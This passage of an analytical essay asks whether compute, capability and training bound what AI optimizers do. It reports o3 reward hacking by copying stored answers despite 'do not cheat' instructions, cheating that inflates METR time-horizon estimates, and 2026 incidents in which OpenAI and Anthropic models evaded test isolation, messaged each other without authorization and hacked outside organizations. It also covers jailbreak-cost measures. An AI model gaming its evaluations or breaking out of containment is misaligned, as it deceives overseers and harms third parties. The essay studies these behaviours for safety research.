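| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| Number List Steganography | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| File Recovery | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |

The first three tasks in the table are from RE-Bench, and the next two individual tasks are from HCAST. METR suggests that the rates differ so much because o3 could read the entire scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks, though those tasks may also be harder. With that access, o3 didn't have to guess where the loopholes were, just as an attacker who can read the kilobyte program's code doesn't.

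The tricks were not new. Copying the stored answer resembles deleting it, which Lehman and colleagues had described seven years earlier. The designers wrongly assumed that the program could not reach the code that scored it. Engineers can remove a loophole like that once they know about it, and METR recommends fixing the scoring code over punishing the model, which might only teach it to cheat less visibly.

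Ignorance of the designers' intentions poorly explains o3's behavior, however. After o3 planned the trick with the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions also made little difference. On the LLM Foundry task, o3 planned to reward hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when the prompt also said "Please do not cheat", and 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences may be due to chance.

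METR describes the cheating it saw as fairly harmless and easy to spot. It knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though participants had a financial incentive to score well. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Eleven hours or 270

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to undermine METR's measurements of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) got three very different estimates from the same runs:

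- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding runs left no data for several of the long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It thought the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based mainly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

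METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. Its measure of the model's capability therefore depends on which strategies it considers legitimate. The 11.3-hour figure is the wrong one for designers who want to use a model's limited ability to bound what it might do, because it counts unintended strategies as failures even when they worked.

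### Incidents in 2026

During tests of their hacking ability in the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

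Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the incident, focusing mostly on July 7 to 13. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

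OpenAI had clearly thought about this kind of event, since it had built controls to prevent it, but it wrongly assumed that the controls would hold. The scale of the event was harder to predict. One of the investigators studies such risks professionally, but she called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and described what had surprised her.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a test environment run by another company. The tests were meant to elicit hacking, so the behavior was foreseeable, but the assumption that the models could not reach real targets was false.

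Anthropic also describes an incident reported on August 4 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so no barrier failed, and only the model's own behavior could have kept it within its task. As in Anthropic's own tests, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

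### How often does this happen?

People publish surprises more readily than uneventful runs, so a collection of striking cases is weak evidence of how common they are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments that produced nothing odd. Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, which makes a result look more predictable once someone has explained it. This warning applies to the judgment that the testers should have anticipated GenProg's tricks.

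Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents, according to the company, as quoted by Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. This rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a model will attack outside systems if it can, because the total may include many runs in which the model had no way to reach them. A more useful figure would be how often the model attacked outside systems in runs where it could reach them.

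Counts can also be too low. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but the company found it only when it went looking in July. METR once compared two ways of detecting reward hacking on the same runs from an older model: checking for suspiciously high scores and having a second model read the transcripts. Both methods caught the same two cases, the score check caught one more, and the second model caught another two. The second model therefore caught two of the three cases that the score check found. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, the four it found suggest a total of six, one of which both methods missed. The number of cases is tiny, and subtle cheating could easily escape both methods, so the true total may be higher.

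For the same reason, a falling count would be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, since this suggested that people would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

A guarantee about an optimizer's search space has to cover the exceptions. One evolved radio refutes the claim that only the circuit can produce the signal, however many ordinary oscillators the same algorithm finds. The rate of exceptions still matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use a system, and on most of METR's tasks, o3 almost always stayed within the rules.

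Rates measured in separate runs can also mislead when agents communicate with each other. About 58 percent of the agents in the OpenAI incident joined the attack on Hugging Face, compared with 0.004 percent of the runs in Anthropic's review. The tests differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's models were more inclined to attack. But OpenAI's agents were communicating, so once some had found a way out, the others didn't have to find it themselves.

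## Do limits on compute and capability bound the search?

An optimizer can't select a strategy it never considers, and real optimizers consider very few of the possible ones. Thompson's algorithm, for example, tested at most 250,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. The reply to the pessimist is therefore that nobody needs a list of bad strategies if the system has too little computing power, ability or time to reach them.

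### Where exhaustive search runs out

As of September 2025, the largest training run in the published estimates of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A language model that can write 1,000 tokens has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. Even if checking a reply took only one operation, a run of that size could check only one in every 2 × 10⁴⁹⁷³ replies.

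Checking a reply takes far more than one operation. A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2NL operations to process L tokens. For a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, a three-token reply takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, and there are 10¹⁵ such replies. Scoring them all would take about a tenth of Epoch's figure, but scoring every four-token reply would take nearly 13,000 times Epoch's figure. Exhaustive search is therefore possible for three-token replies but not for four-token replies, even with a computer a thousand times as powerful.

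### Local search, diminishing returns and slow experiments

Real optimizers search near their current position. Gradient descent measures the slope of the error around the current parameters and takes a small step downhill, so AlphaZero's 700,000 training steps visited only about 700,000 parameter settings. Such a search can settle on an option that beats all its neighbors while a much better one lies elsewhere. Developers also stop training when more of it isn't worth the cost. Stopping early can protect people, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected attributes covers only complete optimization.

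Further searching also brings smaller and smaller gains. If the scores of random plans follow a normal distribution, a one-in-a-thousand plan scores about 3.1 standard deviations above average, a one-in-a-million plan about 4.8, and a one-in-a-billion plan about 6.0. Going from a thousand tries to a million adds about 1.7 standard deviations, and going from a million to a billion adds only about 1.2.

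Some tasks also limit how much greater capability can help. Go players even out an unequal game by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start, and with enough of them a good amateur would beat any program, however capable. People would start a conflict with an AI with a similar advantage, because they would control the factories, power plants and armies, but nobody knows how large that advantage would be.

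Many problems are also intractable, which keeps an optimizer from finding the very best option, but it seldom needs that option. A delivery driver with 60 addresses can choose among about 7 × 10⁷⁹ round trips, and no known method quickly finds the shortest one in every such problem. But simple methods that start with any route and keep making small improvements usually find one within a few percent of the shortest.

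Diminishing returns have a similar weakness as a safeguard, because they apply to the optimizer's score and not to the harm. The agent with the cauldron chose to flood the room because doing so scored just 0.0009 higher than carrying four buckets.

The need for experiments is a better limit. No computer, however fast, can calculate a fact that its data and known physical laws don't determine. Thompson had to play five seconds of tones to each of 250,000 circuits, which comes to about 14 days of a run that took two to three weeks. A faster computer would have saved him very little time. In biology, experiments can take months and living things differ in ways that nobody has recorded, so the need for experiments could hold back even a very intelligent system for a long time.

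The time needed to test a strategy depends on the domain. A system that attacks software can try something and see the result in milliseconds. It can also run many experiments at once, or find an answer in data that people collected for another purpose and never fully used. An operator can control access to a laboratory, but this limits only the strategies that need one.

### Drexler's bounded services

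In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that designers can build such limits into the product. He describes AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Some services build new ones. Together they could do everything people want from a general AI, without any single agent pursuing open-ended goals.

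Drexler argues that stronger optimization for a bounded task makes an AI less dangerous, contrary to a common assumption. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because engineers who optimize for speed remove everything that doesn't contribute to it. Likewise, he expects that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, since that ability would use capacity without improving translations.

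Drexler attaches conditions to this. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and it should penalize the system for the resources it uses and for side effects that matter to people. The system would then incur a penalty even for thinking up a bizarre plan. The penalty for computing doesn't have to match the market price, so developers can set it high enough to suppress unrelated planning. Drexler claims that this can avoid risks "that have never been considered", which the pessimist thinks no designer can do.

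He adds that a system can't act on a fact missing from everything it receives, in training and in use, unless it can infer that fact. Inference also has limits. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone.

Penalties for computing and limits on time don't require a list of bad strategies, so they are a serious answer to the pessimist. A penalty for side effects, however, requires someone to specify which effects matter. Drexler suggests using models that predict human approval, but the objective will also omit whatever those models miss.

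The larger difficulty is that AI companies built broad systems instead. The same language model now translates, writes software and plans journeys, presumably because one broad model is cheaper to train and reuse than thousands of narrow ones. Drexler wrote that optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident, whose assigned task was a test of hacking ability, had enough spare capacity to exchange messages that nobody had authorized. Drexler also says that dangerous agents might emerge unintentionally from combinations of services, and that we need further study of how to avoid this. His argument is a reason to build narrow systems, but it doesn't bound the search of a broad one.

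### Sixty-four continuations

The pessimist can accept the arithmetic about exhaustive search, because a guided search can find a point nobody foresaw without covering the whole space.

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, yet KataGo plays better than any person when it examines about 64 continuations before each move. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million a minute, out of more than 10⁴⁰. Both programs win while examining a tiny fraction of the possible positions because their networks have learned which few continuations are worth examining.

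Such play can also surprise experts. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. A Go board has only 361 points, so a beginner could have listed every available move.

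A guided search needs feedback, however. In the kilobyte example, the searcher succeeded because the program gave a sign each time another byte was right. Without such signs, a limit on compute can be a very good bound. A common 128-bit encryption key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. With one operation per guess, all the operations in Epoch's estimate would test about one key in 680 billion. The bound holds because cipher designers take great care that an almost correct key looks no better than any other wrong one. Even so, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and confidence in the cipher depends largely on decades of failed attempts to find one.

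Nobody designed markets, office networks or human psychology to hide partial progress. For example, an attacker who gets into one computer on a network can tell that the attempt worked and continue from there. So a limit on the number of operations bounds a search only if we also know that the optimizer has no useful information to guide it.

### A limit measured in hours

Designers could instead measure what a system can do and treat that as the limit. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To estimate it, METR fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of completing a task, usually in software, from how long the task takes a skilled person. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

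| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures come from METR's January 2026 table, which predates a correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set took people eight hours or more.

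*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks to the chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

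A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that a 17-hour task is out of reach. For Mythos Preview, the horizon at 80 percent success was about 4 hours. If its 50 percent horizon was exactly 16 hours, a logistic curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, has a simple form:

odds of success = 16 / t

where t is the length of the task in hours. The odds are 4 to 1 at 4 hours and even at 16. For a task of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, they are 1 to 10, so the model would still succeed about 9 percent of the time. Its chance of success would fall to 1 percent only for tasks of almost 1,600 hours.

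This calculation goes far beyond the tasks METR had timed, so its results are only an illustration. It does show why the usual figure, the 50 percent horizon, is a poor safety limit. That figure describes tasks a model can complete about half the time, while a designer who wants to rule out a disaster needs to know what the model can almost never do. METR says that measuring even the 99 percent horizon accurately would take many more tasks. Measuring what a model almost never completes would take extremely long ones.

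### Errors in the limit, and how fast it moves

The measurement has large errors. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent. Cheating makes the errors worse, as the three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight, and it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

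At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30 percent error equals about eight weeks of progress. Suppose a company accepts that its best model can do a week's work and builds its safeguards on the assumption that no model can do a month's. If the trend continues, a new model will be able to do a month's work in a little over seven months.

The trend runs across models, though, and a single model with frozen parameters doesn't move along it. Designers could test one model and claim a limit for that model alone. This bound is more defensible, but it still depends on what people give the model. A model that failed the original test can succeed with better tools, more computing or more attempts. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest how much repeated attempts can help. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third,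 and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third but probably not with the tasks it always failed.

A model's inability to complete long chains of actions can disappear suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a practice network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and no model completed it until April 2026. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of getting each step right, it would complete all 32 in about 3 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it would complete them in about 52 percent. A seemingly modest improvement may therefore be enough for a new model to complete an attack that its predecessor never finished.

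AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress on well-specified tests was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

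Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra AI labor from speeding up research much, as some economists had expected. He argues that a doubling of speed would rule out the strong form of that view, but that a shortage could still slow research later. If he is right, compute may eventually limit progress, but nobody can yet say at what level of ability.

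### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Internal figures from AI companies suggest that models are much less capable than the time horizons imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the charts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those estimates predicted.

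Part of the gap comes from how METR measures tasks. Its tasks are self-contained, and it times people who are new to them. An employee who knows the project might do the same work up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. But even a tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times, and it doesn't explain the slow growth.

Models are also weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included a task to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and progress there may not carry over to work whose success is hard to define.

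This evidence is reassuring about long, subtle schemes that depend on how people will react, because such schemes need judgment at almost every step. It is less reassuring about computer attacks. A machine can check immediately whether a password works or a file opens, so hacking belongs with the tasks on which models improve fastest. Some of the failures at OpenAI and Google may also come from misunderstanding what a colleague wanted, and a misaligned system pursuing its own objective wouldn't have that problem.

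### Robustness per operation

Cryptographers estimate a cipher's work factor, the amount of computing an attacker would need to break it, and seldom claim that the cipher is unbreakable. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose describing the safeguards of language models in the same way in *Risk Under Pressure*.

Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. If an attack succeeds on the first attempt against one model and on the tenth against another, both models score 100 percent after ten attempts, although the second takes much more work to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the computing operations used, including those of any helper model the attacker uses and of the model that judges the replies. They plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average number of operations spent. One summary figure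 is the "compute to 50 percent risk", the number of operations at which half the requests have succeeded.

The method reveals differences that a success rate does not show. Between models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family, the larger one took 20 times as much compute to break with a compute-intensive kind of attack, but only 2.8 times as much with a kind that needs little compute. Someone who tested only the compute-intensive attack would have greatly overestimated the benefit of size. Extra safety training increased the compute needed for some attacks and reduced it for others.

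The amounts of compute are small. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, the highest finite figure for compute to 50 percent risk was about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly a trillionth of Epoch's training estimate. The models tested were small and publicly available, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the numbers don't apply to the leading systems.

Under a bound of this form, no attacker using fewer than F operations could succeed more than, say, half the time. Like the password bound, it would cover attacks that no one has thought of. It could be useful without being perfect, because few attackers will put more into an attack than it is worth to them.

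The experiments don't establish such a claim, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the cost of breaking the model and a guarantee needs a lower bound. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack, none of which adapted to the defense. They cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most had originally been reported to fail almost never. They also record the cost as infinite if an attack hasn't reached 50 percent within ten attempts, even though an eleventh attempt might reach it.

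Attackers can also reuse each other's work. The researchers found that some attacks they developed on a small public model also worked on a larger one from a later generation. Once somebody publishes an attack, others can copy it with almost no effort, so F would have to cover the combined effort of everyone who might be looking. The measure also counts every harmful reply equally, whether an insulting article or help with a weapon.

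When the attacker is a misaligned optimizer, its computing power is the system's own, so the operator can meter it, set a maximum and switch the system off when it reaches that maximum. The limit holds as long as the system can't obtain computing power elsewhere, and the OpenAI models that compromised the company's research infrastructure in 2026 showed that this is not a safe assumption. A cap on what a system computes in use also leaves out the searching done during training. KataGo, for example, needs only 64 continuations a move because an enormous amount of computing went into its network beforehand.

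## Does training limit what a system considers?

KataGo's network directs the program's search to a few good moves because training reinforced moves of that kind. Some alignment researchers think that training limits language models in a similar way, and that this matters for safety. On their view, a trained network carries out habits that earned reward in the past, rather than choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans. If they are right, premise 1 of the pessimist's argument is false or at least exaggerated, and most of the strategy space is irrelevant because the system never searches it.

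### Habits that earned a reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against the common description of reinforcement learning as a process that makes an agent want reward. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network, and the network need not pursue that number or even represent it.

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, shows what the number does. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the next step as

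Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation (a tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero). The algorithm makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. At no point does the network receive its reward as an input.

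In Turner's example, someone presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash and cans when the button is pressed, so each press strengthens the routines for finding trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it could seize the button, but no press has ever reinforced doing so. Seizing it would also turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leaves the trash lying around, an outcome its present habits steer it away from. Turner therefore expects it to leave the button alone.

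Training selects for high reward, but it doesn't necessarily produce a network that seeks reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that. Training also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, as the color red did in Hubinger and colleagues' door example. This makes a reward-seeker less likely, but it doesn't settle what the system will seek.

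Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will learn the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume very thorough exploration. Turner remarks that if such a theorem applied to you, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, you would have to travel there and take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a network directly and don't plan with a model of the world. This excludes AlphaZero, which searches for moves that its network rates highly. One commenter on the post agrees that learned policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but points out that developers use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward.

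Turner has since changed his mind about one step in his argument. He had assumed that a system would form its main habits before it had any concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward and misbehaving AIs before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal itself. He distinguishes that motive from the kind of reward hacking METR saw in o3, since a habit of looking for loopholes is enough to explain a copied answer. So even if he is right that this motive is unlikely, a system could still find the strategies it would have led to.

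### Plans that fool the grader

Turner later applied the idea to planning. Suppose designers who want diamonds train an "actor" to propose plans and a "grader" to predict how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims for the highest grade, a plan that tricks the grader into an absurdly high prediction beats every plan the grader judges accurately, so the actor is in effect searching for the grader's mistakes. Turner was about 95 percent confident that people would not manage to train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. He is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about such systems, and concludes that nobody should build one and that an intelligent system doesn't have to work this way.

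He illustrates the alternative with a mother who can choose what her child will care about. One possible child cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work, so that child benefits from deceiving her. The other cares about working hard. Before school, this second child's friends start talking about a video game. He expects the conversation to distract him in math class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He has considered a few plans and chosen one that leads to more work. Somebody could still trick him into a bad plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that would trick him.

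The number of plans a system considers strongly affects its chance of selecting one that fools the grader. Suppose that one plan in a million would fool the grader and that any such plan gets the top grade. A system that grades three plans drawn at random has about a 0.0003 percent chance of selecting one. If it grades ten million, the chance is about 99.995 percent. The smaller search lowers the risk without anyone improving the grader or listing the plans that fool it.

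The calculation assumes that the three plans are random, but one critic objected that they presumably are not. Training shaped the part of the network that proposes them by selecting for high scores. If a flawed grader awarded those scores, the network may have learned to propose plans that exploit the flaw, and then three plans are enough to include one that does. Another critic doubted that developers would give up planning if it works well. A third pointed out that a plan the programmers regard as a trick might look to the AI like a clever idea, so the AI would not try to avoid it.

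The first objection seems the most damaging to the case for a bound. Considering few plans keeps a system away from strange strategies only if most of the plans it generates are ordinary, and the designers would have to know this about a plan generator they didn't write.

### Is training an adversary?

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 post, thinks computer security is a poor model for this problem. In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that most human activities are unlike security, and that machine learning is peculiar enough to make intuitions from other fields unreliable. He added that nobody recommends the security mindset for raising children, even though children are the closest example we have of intelligent systems acquiring values.

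He also gives the more specific reason that gradient descent doesn't adapt to an alignment technique the way attackers adapt to a defense. Attackers study a defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks, and before long it blocks almost none. If an alignment technique produces a well-behaved AI 99 percent of the time, the next run should succeed about as often.

Pope also doesn't accept that a safe system must withstand every possible input. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could probably make any person act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He cares more about whether a system moves toward such situations or away from them. Adversarial users jailbreak ChatGPT, but ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward jailbreaking itself.

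A commenter replied that even if the training process is neutral, it searches for a program that does well on a given measure of error and a given set of data, and that program might be an adversary. He thought that only a narrow range of measures and data leads to an aligned system, and that developers need the security mindset to choose them. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be "thinking back", but he was more hopeful about the search itself. Researchers had found that with more pretraining, a language model relied less on shallow shortcuts in a small set of examples and more on the linguistic rule behind them. Pope took this as a sign that pretrained models increasingly generalize as people intend.

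Pope and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how often training hits the target, and Pope's 99 percent figure is an assumption. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of the objection in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, where he wrote that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Ordinary development involves such optimization even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a technique works in only 10 of 100 training runs, and a test catches 90 percent of the bad systems while passing all the good ones. A developer who keeps every system that passes will have 10 good systems and 9 bad ones.

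With Pope's figure of 99 good runs in 100, the same test would leave about one bad system in a thousand. The security mindset is therefore much more useful if alignment usually fails than if it usually works.

### Pass@k and the base model

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a network already does, the starting network might limit the result. Developers usually start from a base model, which has learned to predict text. They then often use "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding. Researchers have studied whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

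They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), it has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The table compares two imaginary models. The base model has a 2 percent chance of solving any problem per attempt, while the trained model always solves the same 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest.

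| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| Trained | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

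A model can also guess a numerical answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had given at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could, and it assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions, beat the base model at every k they tested.

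*ProRL*, published by researchers at Nvidia a month later, reached a different conclusion. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a mixture of mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions. The resulting model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weakest. On some tasks the starting model was already good at, that range stayed the same or shrank. Length and variety of training therefore seem to matter, which makes it risky to generalize from the shorter runs that Yue and colleagues studied.

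### Follow-up work in 2026

Cai and colleagues suggest that the limit arises because training can't reinforce a success that it never samples. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and every A are also 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model produces a solution once in 1,000 attempts, about one in 125 groups of eight answers will contain it. For a one-in-a-million solution, the figure is about one in 125,000.

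To get around this, they gave each of five models 256 attempts at every problem, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points from the base models, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. So in their experiments, the limit held under ordinary training, but a few outside examples were enough to raise it.

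Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sides with Yue and colleagues. It argues that without exploration from outside, this kind of training mainly changes the weights on answers the model already samples.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. A stable total can therefore hide movement in both directions.
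- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the order of training matters. After a model had studied correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. Applied directly to a pretrained model, it also raised pass@32.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors, a narrow result that fits the more skeptical view.

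Even if Yue and colleagues were right about all reinforcement learning, their finding would not give designers an informative bound. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so the base model could in principle produce any strategy that a person could write down. Yue and colleagues recognize this and draw their conclusions from numbers of attempts that a laboratory can realistically run. The trained model's habits come from behaviors that its base model shows at least occasionally, and nobody has a list of those.

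Reinforcement learning can also make an occasional behavior habitual without expanding the range of behaviors the model is capable of. If a base model finds a loophole in one attempt out of 1,000 and the loophole scores well, training may make it the usual answer.

### Wrong goals or noise?

The pessimist's argument is most worrying if a system's errors all point the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by researchers who worked with Anthropic, examined whether they do. The method is to give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

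error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. "Incoherence" is variance divided by total error. For example, if a model's answers are off by 3 on average and scatter around that average with a variance of 16, the total error is 3² + 16 = 25 and the incoherence is 16/25, or 64 percent. The error should be mostly bias if a system competently pursues a wrong goal, and mostly variance if it fails to pursue any goal consistently.

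The researchers tested leading models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often no more coherent, and sometimes less, on hard tasks. The researchers suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

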